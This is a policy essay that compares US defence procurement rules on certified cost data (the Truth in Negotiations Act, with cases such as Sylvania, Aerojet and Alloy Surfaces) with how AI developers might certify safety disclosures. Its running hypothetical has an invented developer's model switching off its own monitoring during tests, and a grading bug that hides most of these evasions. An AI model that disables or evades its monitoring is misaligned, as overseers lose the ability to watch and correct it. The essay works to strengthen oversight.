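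*Texas Instruments* (1987) was about a report that mixed facts and judgments. For each part of a unit, the company's estimators picked the past job they thought would best predict future costs, then added up the costs of these jobs to estimate the cost of the unit. The company disclosed this report, explained the method, and separately disclosed the costs of all its jobs. The government complained that the method was inaccurate. But according to *Try, Try Again* (2020), the law firm Morrison Foerster's commentary on a later case, only data have to be accurate and complete, not methods of estimating. The government had all the job costs and could have chosen different ones.

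### Alloy Surfaces and the half-finished flares

In that later case, *Alloy Surfaces Company, Inc.* (Woodrow, 2020), the contractor did not disclose the mixed document. Alloy made decoy flares that helicopters fire to draw away heat-seeking missiles. In 2006 it was making 25,000 to 35,000 a month in one plant, and the Army asked for 80,000 for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. To reach that number, Alloy planned to expand a second plant, open a third and hire 234 people.

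Alloy had also just automated much of its work in the first plant, where it was filling an order for 33,379 flares. Its proposal for the big new order used labour and material figures from older jobs, when each flare took more of both, instead of figures from the automated job. The two sides agreed on a price of about $57 million on September 25, 2006. In 2014 the Army demanded $15.9 million back because Alloy had not disclosed the job cost sheets for the automated work.

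The sheets contained real costs, such as money already spent on materials. But the Army needed the cost per flare, and many flares were unfinished, so Alloy's staff had to estimate how many finished flares the partial work was equivalent to. For example, if a factory has 1,000 flares and its managers think they are half finished, it counts them as 500. If the managers think they are only 40% finished, it counts them as 400, and the cost per flare rises by a quarter even though the factory has spent the same amount.

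The Board ruled for Alloy, holding that the sheets mixed fact and judgment and were not certain enough to certify as cost or pricing data. The Army pointed out that the last estimate before the agreement was within 0.0001 hours of the final figure. But according to Inside Government Contracts' summary of the decision, the figure was still an estimate when the two sides agreed on the price, and its later accuracy did not make it a fact. The Board also saw no clear point near the end of production at which such estimates become certain enough to qualify.

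Once Alloy had counted its stock and checked the time sheets, it finished a reliable report, a few days after the price agreement. The Board found no evidence that Alloy had delayed the work, and Inside Government Contracts suggests that Alloy may have benefited from following its normal procedure.

The Army would have lost even if the sheets had counted as facts. It already knew that automation saved labour, and its engineers had made their own, lower estimates. The two sides mainly disagreed about how inefficient the new plants would be, and the sheets from the old plant could not settle that. The contracting officer, who negotiated for the Army, never asked for the sheets. She testified that she had signed assuming the Army could recover any overcharge later. The Board replied that the law doesn't let the government reprice a contract this way after the award.

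The ruling on facts and judgments is reasonable for the flares, because the costs to date meant little without the estimated number of flares. But applying it broadly to AI safety would be risky. Early results often mix facts with interpretation, and a developer could keep a worrying finding in a "preliminary" analysis until after signing. A safety certificate could reduce this risk by covering the underlying records, such as testers' prompts and the model's answers, which exist before anyone interprets them.

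### Handing over the file

A contractor can technically share a fact and still hide it, for example by leaving it in a room full of documents. The instructions for TINA's proposal format distinguish submitting data from "merely making available books, records, and other documents without identification". An older edition, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Instructions for Submitting Cost/Price Proposals When Cost or Pricing Data Are Required* (2024), makes the same distinction. The contractor must either give the data to the contracting officer or an authorised representative, or specifically identify the data in writing. If new data arrive later, the contractor must show clearly how they relate to the proposed price.

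In *M-R-S Manufacturing v. United States* (1974), the US Court of Claims held that a contractor fails in this duty if it neither hands over relevant information nor makes the government aware of its significance. So handing over the information can be enough. If Ostrander sends the contracting officer the time sheets for the last 60 gearboxes and lists them in the index, the Army can calculate the 82 hours itself. But if the sheets are scattered through 9,000 pages of factory records that Army auditors may inspect whenever they like, Ostrander has to identify the right pages and explain that they affect the estimate of 95 hours.

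Lawyers call this meaningful disclosure. The government doesn't have to ask for the data first. A contractor also can't defend itself by saying that the contracting officer should have noticed the problem, unless the contractor did something to point it out. *Alloy Surfaces* limits how much these rules help a careless buyer, because what the Army already knew made it harder to show that the missing sheets had changed the price.

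This matters a lot for AI because developers hold so many records. Larkfield, the invented AI developer whose model switched off a monitoring program during testing, might give an outside evaluator access to all 40,000 of its test transcripts, one of which contains the episode. Larkfield could truthfully say that it had withheld nothing, but under TINA's standard it would not have disclosed the episode.

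The outcome is less clear if Larkfield puts the episode on page 171 of a long report and describes it as "unexpected process termination in run 3112". Larkfield has handed over the information, so it might satisfy a literal reading of *M-R-S*. But most readers wouldn't realize that the model had switched off its own monitoring. A rule for safety disclosures should require a plain description of what happened and a reference to it wherever the report discusses monitoring. Otherwise, companies could hide incidents more easily by writing longer reports.

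### The equivalent facts for an AI model

TINA's definition depends on a particular decision, the agreement on a price. An AI version would also need one, such as the decision to release a model or start using it internally. The certificate could then cover all facts that a prudent evaluator would reasonably expect to affect that decision significantly. The table sorts ten kinds of safety information under this definition. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training. Eliciting a capability means trying to get the model's best performance, for example with better prompts, tools or extra training.

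| Information | Type | What someone could certify | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every evaluation run | Fact | Date, model version, settings and result | Which runs matter most |
| Scores of discarded checkpoints | Fact | Each score and the version tested | What they imply about the released model |
| Periods when a safeguard was off | Fact | Start and end times, systems affected | How much harm this could have allowed |
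| Effort spent eliciting capabilities | Mixed | Staff hours, computing power, methods tried | Whether more effort would have revealed more |
| Known test flaws | Mixed | Faulty or leaked questions that staff found | How much they distort the score |
| Scores that depend on a grader | Mixed | The model's answers, the grading rules, the grades | Whether the grades are right |
| Incident logs | Mixed | Times, transcripts and actions taken | What counts as an incident and how serious it was |
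| Staff dissent | Mixed | That an employee objected in writing, and to what | Whether the objection is right |
| Estimated speed-up of AI research | Judgment | The measurements and survey answers behind it | The estimate |
| Overall risk rating | Judgment | The evidence that staff considered | The rating |

Developers rarely have to mention discarded checkpoints, although those checkpoints' scores can be important. Suppose Larkfield tests 12 checkpoints for help with biological weapons. Eleven score above its danger threshold, and it releases the twelfth, which scores just below. The released model may be safer, perhaps because Larkfield trained it differently. But its lower score may also be luck, so a prudent evaluator would want to know about the other 11 before trusting it. A certificate that covered only the released model would omit those 11 results.

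The risk rating is at the opposite end of the table. A certificate could not guarantee that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models is "low", and requiring such a guarantee would be a bad idea, because a company that had to pay whenever a cautious judgment proved wrong would write vaguer judgments. But the certificate could cover the evidence behind the rating. For example, METR judged that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked in public, and the withheld examples behind that judgment are largely facts. A certificate could likewise cover the indicators behind an estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, though not the estimate itself.

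Items that mix fact and judgment, such as staff dissent, are harder to classify. An employee who thinks a model is unsafe is giving an opinion. But under TINA, management decisions count as facts even though they result from judgment, and a written objection is a fact in the same sense. If three of the five people who ran a test objected to how the system card described it, a prudent reader would want to know. However, if every written doubt has to go to a regulator, employees may stop putting their doubts in writing, or managers may ask them to stop. A narrower rule could cover only formal objections to the release or to the published conclusions, without the employees' names.

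Each transcript in an incident log is a fact, but nobody can read hundreds of millions of them, so a developer has to search them and summarise what it finds. The raw records are easy to certify but nearly useless to a reader. A useful summary is harder to certify because it depends on the developer's judgment about what to look for.

A certificate could deal with this by covering the search as well as the incidents it found. The developer would state which transcripts it searched, how it searched them, how many it flagged and how many it reviewed, all of which an auditor can check. If Anthropic had certified that its first, incomplete search for break-ins covered every transcript from the relevant tests, an auditor could have shown that this was false by comparing the search with the list of tests, without anyone having to argue about how serious the missed incident was.

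Much of this material could not be public, for the same reasons that developers redact their reports. This is less of a problem under TINA, because contractors give their data to the government buyer. An AI developer would probably have to give the complete record to a regulator or a trusted evaluator, and the certificate would state what the developer had given them.

### TINA's format and the existing AI templates

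AI developers already have templates for reporting safety tests. STREAM (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to explain why a test is relevant to a threat, how they built and graded it, which version of the model they tested, how they elicited its capabilities, how it scored compared with humans, and how they interpreted the results.

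STREAM's format is more useful than TINA's for judging a single test. For example, it covers how hard the testers tried to elicit a capability, and a low score means little if they barely tried. But it mainly improves the description of the evaluations that a developer reports, so Larkfield could describe four reassuring tests in full detail and leave out a fifth. TINA's index is cruder, but it covers all the certified data behind a price, and someone then signs a statement that the data are complete.

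The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, comes closer to TINA in what developers must disclose. Developers that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report when they release one of the most capable models. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It includes the results of relevant evaluations, reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

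Random samples are a good addition because the developer can't pick only the examples that look best. TINA's format doesn't include them and relies instead on the government's right to examine records. But five samples are too few to reveal rare behaviour. If a model tries to evade monitoring in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The Code also calls for particular outputs that materially help in understanding a risk, which should cover some of these cases if the developer finds and recognises them.

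Neither template requires an index of every evaluation run, including abandoned ones, or a signed statement that nothing relevant is missing. Adding these requirements would be fairly simple in principle. Developers could still use STREAM's questions to describe each test and report the results in the Model Report. The index would list every run of every relevant test, along with the discarded checkpoints, and an employee would certify that it was complete. Compiling it might be expensive for a company whose teams run thousands of small experiments without central records, so the rule would need to define which tests are relevant.

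### Tests that nobody ran

TINA's certificate covers only facts that exist. If Ostrander never asks a second supplier for a quote, it has no second quote to disclose, and its certificate can be true even if the Army overpays. Similarly, if Larkfield never tests whether its model can evade monitoring, it can truthfully certify that it has disclosed every result. A developer that fears what a test might show could decide not to run it.

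Other parts of TINA's system do make contractors produce information. The proposal format requires Ostrander to analyse its subcontractors' proposed prices and include the analyses in its submission. If Ostrander hasn't done an analysis, the Army can see that it is missing and ask for it, because the government knows in advance what a reasonable proposal should contain.

An AI rule could work similarly. A regulator could publish a list of dangerous capabilities and behaviours and require developers to enter a test result for each or write "not tested". Somebody can certify "not tested" because it is a statement of fact. It would also help readers of a system card, who cannot now tell whether Larkfield never ran a test or ran it and left out the result.

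The list would still include only the dangers its writers had thought of, and a weak test would fill a row just as well as a good one. The certificate should therefore also cover incidents that happen during tests of something else. For example, Larkfield's model might have switched off its monitoring during an ordinary coding test, and Larkfield would have the log even if the list had no row for that behaviour.

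## The cutoff date

Companies keep learning new things, so a contractor can certify that its data are complete only as of a particular date. *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code sets this as the day the two sides agree on the price, unless they choose another date as close to the agreement as practicable. The contractor signs the certificate afterwards.

Suppose Ostrander, the invented gearbox maker, agrees with the Army on a price of $56 million on September 10 and signs its certificate on September 17. On September 2, its bearing supplier, Pell, had emailed Ostrander's purchasing department to cut Pell's price by $800,000, but nobody told the negotiators. On September 14, a steel supplier emails to cut its price by $300,000. Ostrander has both emails when it signs, but the certificate covers only Pell's, which the Army could have used to bargain on September 10. The steel email did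 not exist then, so Ostrander can keep the $300,000.

The cutoff date comes well after the proposal, and the contractor has to keep its data current in between, according to the National Law Review. Even if Pell had quoted the higher price when Ostrander submitted its proposal, Ostrander would still have to disclose the September 2 email.

Events after the cutoff date can help auditors find older omissions. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits contractors for the Pentagon, suggests in its manual that auditors check purchase orders from the six months after certification (DCAA 2025). If Ostrander buys a part in October for much less than the price it gave the Army, it has not necessarily broken any rule, but an auditor has reason to check whether it already had a lower quote in September.

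A supplier can have its own cutoff date. If Ostrander agrees on a price with Pell before it agrees on one with the Army, Pell's data have to be right as of the date of its agreement with Ostrander. Ostrander must still tell the Army about later news that could lower what it pays Pell, such as a fall in Pell's labour rates under a contract with a flexible price.

### Facts the negotiators did not know

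A contractor is responsible only for data that were "reasonably available" to it on the cutoff date. Judges have applied this standard strictly against contractors.

The best-known case is *Sylvania Electric Products, Inc. v. United States* (1973). Sylvania sold the Air Force electronics for two special receiving sets. They negotiated from September 28 to October 2, 1964, and settled on $4,614,000 after splitting their last difference of about $600,000. Sylvania signed its certificate the same day. But a supplier had lowered its prices for rack hardware on September 15, and Sylvania had sent the supplier a purchase order on September 18. The negotiators never heard about the price cut.

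Sylvania argued that the new prices were not reasonably available because such information took "approximately thirty to thirty-seven days" to reach its negotiators. The US Court of Claims called this "untenable, even ludicrous" and said a simple telephone call would have solved the problem. The omission, together with other errors and outdated quotes, cost Sylvania $239,913.75, about 5% of the price.

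Sylvania had also received a lower quote for power supplies on September 10, but didn't award that subcontract until November. It still had to disclose the quote, because it knew before the talks that it would have to use this supplier. A company therefore can't avoid disclosing a fact by delaying the paperwork until after the cutoff date.

The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals held in *Aerojet-General* (1969) that data can be reasonably available even if the contractor's negotiators don't know about them, as the National Law Review explains. The Federal Acquisition Regulation now treats data anywhere in the contractor's or a subcontractor's organisation as reasonably available if they concern matters significant to the contractor's management and to the government.

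A later dispute with Aerojet was about quotes that nobody at the company had read. As Administrative Judge Tunks described it, Aerojet had competing quotes from suppliers in a locked bid box before it agreed on a price with the government, and didn't disclose them. The government claimed this had raised the price by $487,374. Aerojet replied that the quotes weren't "cost or pricing data" and weren't reasonably available. It lost before the Board and again in the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 2002. If the opposite rule applied to AI, a developer could leave an outside tester's report unopened until after launch and truthfully say it didn't know the result.

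The most far-reaching decision was *Baldwin Electronics* (1976), in which the Board held that data can be reasonably available even when the government gives the contractor an extraordinarily short, and arguably unreasonable, deadline for its proposal.

It makes sense to be strict about internal delay, because a company controls how fast its departments communicate, and excusing slow communication would give it a reason to keep communication slow. *Baldwin* is harder to defend, since the buyer sets the deadline and then benefits from the contractor's haste. But the basic remedy is mild, because an honest contractor gives back only the amount by which the omission raised the price, with interest. A safety rule that imposed large fines on the same strict test would be much harsher, and it should probably be more lenient toward a company that searched carefully but missed something than toward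 one that never searched.

But an AI developer would have a weaker excuse than Baldwin did, because it usually picks its own release date. If it runs out of time to collect its test results, it can wait another week.

### The sweep

Contractors search the whole company before they sign, because a single forgotten email can make a certificate wrong. Williams (2018), in *"TINA" Sweep Policy Change*, a presentation for the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, traced these sweeps to the 1980s, when companies wanted fewer defective pricing findings against them. The law requires the contractor to have disclosed everything already, but it doesn't require a sweep.

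At Ostrander, a sweep might go like this:

1. The two sides agree on $56 million, and the contracts manager records the date.
2. She lists the data that Ostrander has disclosed so far and sends the list to purchasing, production, accounting and the main suppliers.
3. Each of them looks for anything newer or missing that existed on September 10. Purchasing finds Pell's email.
4. Each department confirms that it has nothing else. The consulting firm Aprio describes getting this agreement from all pertinent employees as the purpose of the sweep.
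5. Ostrander's pricing staff work out how the new data affect the price. Pell's email takes $800,000 off the cost of bearings, and Ostrander's overhead and profit on that amount fall too.
6. The manager sends the Army the email, an explanation and the signed certificate.

The search in steps 2 to 4 can take weeks in a company with many suppliers. Dentons' *DP/DPAP Guidance Increases Defective Pricing Risk For Contractors Certifying Current Cost/Pricing Data* (2018) notes that contractors try to include subcontractors' data in the sweep. Ostrander therefore has to wait for Pell, which may have to wait for its own suppliers.

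Step 6 then causes another delay. The Army, which thought it had a price, now has to read the new data, estimate their effect and bargain again. Williams complained that the Pentagon's old 1989 policy required two negotiations for every purchase. He also thought it gave contractors a reason to hold data back. A company with bad news could wait for the sweep, hope to find other data to offset it, and then hand over everything unsorted after the Army's pricing specialists had moved on.

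Figures for the delay from sweeps alone are scarce. GAO found that the Pentagon's median time to award contracts of $50 million or more rose from 185 days in fiscal year 2019 to 255 days in 2022, but those figures cover the whole award process, which many other things can slow down. In a separate review of spare parts purchases, GAO found that the Pentagon had no way to monitor how long contractors took to hand over data that they don't have to certify. Sylvania's 30 to 37 days is one of the few specific numbers, and it measures only how long news took to travel inside one company in 1964.

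### Attempts to shorten it

In a June 2018 memo, the Pentagon's pricing director, Shay Assad, told contracting officers to ask for the certificate within five business days of the price agreement. If a contractor sent more data after the agreement, officers were to award the contract anyway and consider the data later. Arnold & Porter's *Three Recent Developments Impact TINA Compliance* (2018) quotes his complaint that contractors were late in collecting data they should have provided before agreeing on a price. If the Army had followed this policy with Ostrander, it would have signed at $56 million with Pell's email in its files and then asked for the overcharge back.

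Contractors' lawyers strongly opposed this policy. Arnold & Porter objected that a sweep is "never a five-day process". Sheppard Mullin's *OSD Issues Policy Guidance Rejecting "Sweeps" Data* (2018) called the policy absurd because officials would ignore data a contractor offered them and then bring a claim over the same data. The firm also worried that if a contractor signed before finishing its sweep, whistleblowers might accuse it of recklessness and sue under the False Claims Act.

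Assad was right that the law requires the data before the handshake, and that a routine second round gives sellers less reason to provide it on time. But the other side also had a point, because a buyer that knowingly signs at the wrong price creates a dispute it could have settled in a short meeting.

Under the Pentagon's current guidance on applying the Federal Acquisition Regulation, officers can either tell the contractor in writing that they will review late data only after the award, or cancel the price agreement, negotiate a new price and ask for a new certificate. They can't accept a certificate that the contractor has reworded to include data it submitted after the agreement. They should refer persistently late contractors to DCAA, which may find fault with how those companies prepare their estimates.

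Cancelling the agreement also moves the cutoff date. Suppose the Army reopens the talks because of Pell's email and settles on a new price on September 24. The new certificate covers everything up to that day, so Ostrander now has to disclose the $300,000 saving on steel. It also has to sweep again, and might find something else.

Ostrander's liability also depends on how the Army handles the late data. DCAA tells its auditors to treat data as disclosed if the contracting officer reviewed them. If the officer put off considering the data until after the award, the auditor still has to prove every element of defective pricing, including that the omission raised the price.

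Sheppard Mullin suggested that contractors finish the sweep before they agree on a price, or refuse to close the deal until the government considers the late data. DCAA would also prefer companies to search throughout the negotiation. This avoids a second round of negotiation but makes the first one longer.

The firm also suggested agreeing on an earlier cutoff date. The regulation encourages this for data that companies update only at intervals. For example, Ostrander might close its books monthly and need three weeks to work out its overhead costs. On September 10 its latest reliable figures would be those for July. The two sides could agree on a July 31 cutoff for overhead and keep September 10 for suppliers' quotes, which take a minute to forward.

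Early cutoffs are useful only if the gap they leave is short and suits the type of data. If Ostrander could choose July 31 for everything, it could omit Pell's email. TINA guards against this by requiring both sides to agree on the cutoff date and to set it as close as practicable to the date of the price agreement.

The Pentagon has also looked for ways to need less data. In 2018 it asked Congress to let the government and the contractor agree beforehand on which data the contractor must certify, according to Edwards (2018), in *Shay Assad*. ExecutiveGov also reported a plan to use one set of data to price the first year of a sole-source contract and forecast prices for the next two. This saves work, but the later prices depend on older data.

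By contrast, a 2026 Pentagon memo directs officials to explore software that would pull cost data straight from contractors' financial systems, according to Federal Publications Seminars. In principle, the Army could then see a new purchase order as soon as Ostrander recorded it. But it would not see the new price in Pell's email until someone at Ostrander entered it.

### Seven dates in a model release

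A price agreement between two parties on one contract happens on a single day. An AI release involves no such agreement, and the developer may keep training the model after the main tests, let its staff use it before the public does, and receive some test results after launch. A rule therefore has to choose the cutoff date.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI developer, releases a new model on this schedule:

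- May 20: Larkfield tests checkpoint 8 to see whether it evades monitoring. It does so in 2 of 200 runs.
- May 22: Larkfield declares testing finished.
- May 25: After a little more training, Larkfield picks checkpoint 9 for release and does not repeat the test.
- May 27: Staff start using checkpoint 9 for their own work.
- May 30: A member of the red team, which attacks the model to find weaknesses, sees checkpoint 9 switch off its monitoring in 3 of 10 long coding tasks. She posts the transcripts in her team's chat. The colleague who is writing the system card isn't in that chat.
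- June 1: Larkfield releases checkpoint 9 with a system card that reports 2 evasions in 200 runs.
- June 10: An engineer finds that the scoring program for the May test counted a run as safe whenever the monitor crashed. The correct result is 38 in 200.

The table shows what a certificate would cover under three possible cutoff dates, if Larkfield had to meet TINA's standard.

| Fact | End of testing (May 22) | First internal use (May 27) | Release (June 1) |
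|---|---|---|---|
| Test result for checkpoint 8 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| No repeat test on checkpoint 9 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Red-team finding in the chat | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Scoring bug | Only if reasonably available by May 22 | Only if reasonably available by May 27 | Only if reasonably available by June 1 |

The end of testing is the worst choice of cutoff date. Larkfield decides when testing has ended, and its red team was still testing on May 30. A developer could declare testing over after a good result and treat any later tests as informal. It could also certify tests of a model that nobody outside the company will use.

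The date of first internal use is a better cutoff for some dangers. If a model may attack the company's own systems, the risk starts when employees give it access to those systems, which for some models could be months before release. By June 1, checkpoint 9 had been working inside Larkfield for five days. But a certificate dated May 27, when that work began, leaves out the red team's finding, which is what readers of the system card would most want to know.

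The release date covers the most, and outsiders can see when it happens. Under this rule the system card is clearly incomplete, because the red-team transcripts were in the company's records two days before release. Under *Aerojet-General* and *Sylvania*, Larkfield would have little room to argue that the card's author hadn't seen them. The author could have learned of them just by asking the red team, "Have you found anything since May 22?"

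Larkfield may not have to read every chat message before each release to meet a test this strict. A sweep could start by asking each person who tested the model to confirm that they have reported everything relevant. An AI system could then search the chats and logs for anything they forgot. Anthropic has already searched hundreds of millions of transcripts this way, so a large developer may find a sweep easier than a gearbox maker does. The search can still miss things, as Anthropic's first one did.

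The scoring bug is the hardest fact to place before or after the cutoff. Larkfield discovered it on June 10, but the program had been miscounting since May 20, so the published result was already wrong on the day of release. Under TINA, the question would be whether the correct result was reasonably available by then. It probably was if 36 of the logs contained an obvious warning that the monitor had crashed and nobody had opened them. If an expert needed a week to trace the fault to an obscure piece of outside software, the correct result probably wasn't reasonably available, and the certificate was true when Larkfield signed it.

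### Tests that finish after launch

Some tests will still be running on any cutoff date. An outside laboratory might begin a six-week study of biological risks on May 15 and finish it on June 26. Larkfield can't certify a final result on June 1, but it can certify that the study is under way, what the study is testing and which results it has received so far. Readers would then know to expect more results. The certificate should also cover the transcripts that exist on June 1, so that Larkfield can't hold back a worrying early result by calling it preliminary.

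For slow work such as expert grading, the rule could allow earlier cutoffs, as TINA does. Larkfield and a regulator might agree that graded answers need to be complete only to May 25, but incidents and red-team findings to the hour of release. The regulator has to agree to the cutoffs because a developer that could set its own would have the same temptation as Ostrander with its July 31 date.

Outside testers may also learn something after they deliver a report. If a laboratory finishes on May 10 and emails Larkfield a correction on May 28, Larkfield should have to pass it on, just as Ostrander has to pass on later news about Pell's costs.

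### One date or continuing updates

TINA can use a single cutoff date because the price agreement is a single decision. If Ostrander finds a cheaper source of steel after it and the Army agree on $56 million, that doesn't make the decision less informed. A single date also makes the certificate easier to check, because the auditor compares what the company disclosed with what it had on that day. The signer also knows when the job is finished.

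A safety disclosure stays in use for longer. Every day after June 1, people choose whether to use Larkfield's model, and Larkfield can still restrict, repair or withdraw it. If the company learns on June 10 that its model evades monitoring in 19% of runs instead of 1%, that information is as useful as it would have been in May. If the certificate covered only the release date and an obscure bug had caused the error, Larkfield could leave the wrong number on its website for a year without making the certificate false.

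The 2018 sweep policy would also work badly here. The Army can sign a contract at a price it knows may be wrong because it can get the money back later, but a later payment can't undo the harm from a dangerous release. If the red team's finding turns up during a sweep an hour before launch, Larkfield and anyone who has to approve the release should read it before going ahead, even if this delays the launch by a week.

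A continuing duty has its own problems. Developers find bugs all the time, and a rule that made them report each one would make the important corrections hard to find. Auditors would have to establish when the company learned each fact, which is harder than checking what information it had on one day. The duty might also discourage testing after release, since a company wouldn't have to report problems it never found. Laws on hazardous products already impose continuing duties to report, so these problems are not unique to AI.

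Combining the two is probably best. Larkfield would certify on June 1 that its disclosures were complete as of release. After that, it would have to correct them whenever it learned something that a prudent evaluator would expect to significantly change one of the disclosures' conclusions. It would have to correct a count of 2 evasions that should have been 38, but not a typo in a test prompt. If the deadline were 15 days, as for incident reports in California, Larkfield would have until June 25 to correct the count.

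These duties should carry separate liability. A correction on June 12 would not prove that Larkfield had lied on June 1, and the rule should state this so that companies don't hesitate to make corrections. But if the engineer reported the bug on June 10 and managers did not disclose it until September, Larkfield would have broken the duty to update even if its original certificate was perfect. To keep the company looking for problems, the rule could also require it to repeat the main tests every six months and either certify the results or write "not tested".

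Changes to the model need a new certificate instead of a correction. TINA treats contracts similarly. If the Army and Ostrander later agree on a large enough change to the gearbox order, Ostrander has to certify the data behind the new price. Larkfield should likewise certify again when it replaces checkpoint 9 with a version that is much more capable or has different safeguards. Minor updates could wait for the six-monthly certificate, because otherwise developers that change their models every week would be sweeping all the time.

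For models that staff use long before release, a regulator could ask for a shorter certificate at the start of internal use, covering only dangers that arise inside the company, such as evading monitoring or stealing passwords. This certificate could remain confidential. Under this rule, Larkfield would have had to admit on May 27 that it had never tested checkpoint 9 for evasion, and somebody might have asked it to run the test before giving the model to its engineers.

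## What the government must prove, and what it has recovered

To recover money, the government must prove both that a contractor's certificate was wrong and that the missing information raised the price. It has lost a very large case because it couldn't prove the effect on price.

Suppose Ostrander, the invented gearbox maker, never finds the email in which its supplier Pell cut the price of bearings by $800,000. Ostrander signs its certificate, the Army pays the full $56 million, and an auditor comes across the email two years later. According to the National Law Review, the Army then has to prove five things:

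1. Pell's new price was cost or pricing data.
2. Ostrander had it reasonably available on the cutoff date.
3. Ostrander did not meaningfully disclose it to the Army.
4. The Army relied on the defective data, in this case the old bearing price.
5. This reliance raised the contract price.

The government must show that each of these is more likely true than not, the usual standard in American civil cases. The email and the Army's files should settle what Ostrander knew and what it disclosed. Reliance and the effect on the price are harder to prove, because the Army has to show how the negotiation would have gone if its negotiators had seen one more document.

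Courts presume that the government's negotiators relied on the contractor's data, and that each dollar of overstated cost added a dollar to the price. Ostrander can rebut either presumption with evidence, and the Army would then have to prove that point itself.

Ostrander could rebut reliance by showing that nobody in the Army looked at its bearing costs, or that the Army worked from an estimate that did not depend on Ostrander's data, even indirectly. Janice Muskopf, who used to settle defective pricing cases as a Pentagon contracting officer, cites a handbook that counts indirect reliance as reliance, such as using an audit that drew on the contractor's data.

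The U.S. Code bars four other defences. Ostrander can't avoid liability by refusing to sign the certificate, or by arguing that the contracting officer should have spotted the error. It also can't argue that the two sides agreed on a total of $56 million but not on a price for bearings, or that the Army would have paid that total anyway because nobody else makes the gearbox.

TINA would hardly work without the ban on the sole-source argument, because almost any contractor it covers could say that the buyer had no choice. One contractor won with a similar argument in *Universal Restoration* (1986). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Wynne, Secretary of the Air Force v. United Technologies Corp* (2006) recounts that the contractor had charged an excessive overhead rate, but the government recovered nothing because the contractor showed it would have refused any lower price.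 Congress barred the sole-source defence in 1986. A safety rule should bar it too, because an AI developer with the strongest model on the market could claim that customers would have used the model whatever the system card said.

### Calculating the overcharge

The simplest calculation comes from *Hardie-Tynes* (1976), a decision of the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals. A contractor based its price for 85 parts on a supplier's quote of $37.82 each and did not disclose another quote of $16.50. It owed the difference of $21.32 per part, or $1,812.20 in total, plus the overhead and profit it had added to that amount, and interest. If overhead had been 20% and profit 10%, the total before interest would have been about $2,392.

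At the same rates, Pell's $800,000 would cost Ostrander $1,056,000, a little under 2% of the contract price. But Ostrander had lowered its price from $60 million to $56 million, so it might argue that the Army had already bargained away some of the excess. It would have to show that part of the reduction was for bearings. If the Army's notes recorded a $300,000 cut to the bearing costs, the overstatement would fall to $500,000, but if they recorded only cuts to labour, it would stay at $800,000.

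Contractors have also persuaded the Board that an undisclosed price was less useful than it looked. One had left out a price that the supplier had since withdrawn because its costs had risen. Another had left out a cheaper quote for supplies that would have needed extra work, and the Board split the difference between the two prices. In a dispute over labour costs, the government wanted to use undisclosed figures from less than three months of an 18-month programme, and the Board decided that figures from such a short period would not have affected the negotiation much.

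A contractor can also subtract some of its own mistakes in the government's favour, which lawyers call offsets. Suppose Ostrander had also overlooked an August email from a steel supplier that raised a price by $200,000. The Army would have paid more if it had known, so Ostrander could reduce the $800,000 to $600,000. Ostrander would have to certify that it believed it was entitled to the offset, and prove that the email existed before the price agreement. It couldn't claim the offset if it had known its certificate was false about the steel price, and it couldn't use an error on another contract. Offsets also can't raise the contract price, so if the steel had gone up by $1 million, Ostrander would owe nothing, but the Army wouldn't owe it the other $200,000.

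Offsets make sense for money because an overcharge and an undercharge cancel out, but they would be a mistake in a safety rule. If Larkfield, the invented AI developer, leaves out both an alarming result on whether its model evades monitoring and a reassuring result on whether the model helps with weapons, the second omission doesn't make the first less dangerous.

### When an omission becomes fraud

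An honest contractor repays the overcharge with interest. The interest runs from the date the government paid for the finished goods and compounds daily. If the contractor knew the data were defective, TINA lets the government charge a penalty equal to the overpayment. The government can instead sue for triple damages under the False Claims Act, which also covers recklessness. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for major fraud or false statements. The government may also suspend a company from new contracts.

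For Ostrander's $1,056,000, this means:

| What happened at Ostrander | What it owes |
|---|---|
| Nobody told the negotiators about the email | $1,056,000 plus interest |
| Ostrander knew its data were defective, under TINA's own penalty | $2,112,000 plus interest |
| Ostrander knew or was reckless, under the False Claims Act | $3,168,000 plus a penalty for each false claim |

Congress added the interest and TINA's penalty in 1985 because contractors that only had to repay overcharges had little reason to get their data right. But GAO (1993) found no case in which a contracting officer had charged the penalty, and the Pentagon knew of none. Officers saw a knowing violation as practically the same as fraud, which they refer to the Justice Department. They did not always charge interest either. Officers had not followed the rules in seven of the ten cases GAO checked where interest was due.

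In practice, TINA treats most omissions as accidents and a few as fraud, with little in between. Muskopf, who has worked in the field for more than 30 years, says that findings of defective pricing rarely amount to fraud, and that data can easily be missed on a large purchase. An AI rule would also need a penalty for carelessness that officials could impose without accusing anyone of lying.

### Seventeen years over jet engines

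The government learned its most expensive lesson about reliance when buying fighter engines. Pratt & Whitney, then a division of United Technologies, had long been the only supplier of engines for the F-15 and F-16 when the Air Force made it compete with GE in the early 1980s. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. United Technologies Corp* (2015), Pratt gave false information in its 1983 offer about its materials, expected inflation and suppliers' discounts. Pratt was trying to discourage the Air Force from dividing the work, but the Air Force divided it anyway and gave GE three quarters of the engines in the first year.

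In 1998 the Air Force tried to recover about $300 million under TINA. The Board first found that the Air Force had relied on some defective data but that Pratt's offsets were larger than the overcharge. It then reconsidered and found that the Air Force had not relied on the data at all. No Air Force auditor, price analyst or contracting official had reviewed the cost data behind Pratt's final offer before the Air Force accepted it. In each later year, the Air Force asked both companies to improve their offers and recorded in its own files that the resulting prices were fair because of a "market test between the competitors". About 17 years after the Air Force accepted the final offer, two officials testified that they had relied on the data being accurate, but the Board found their testimony too vague to be convincing.

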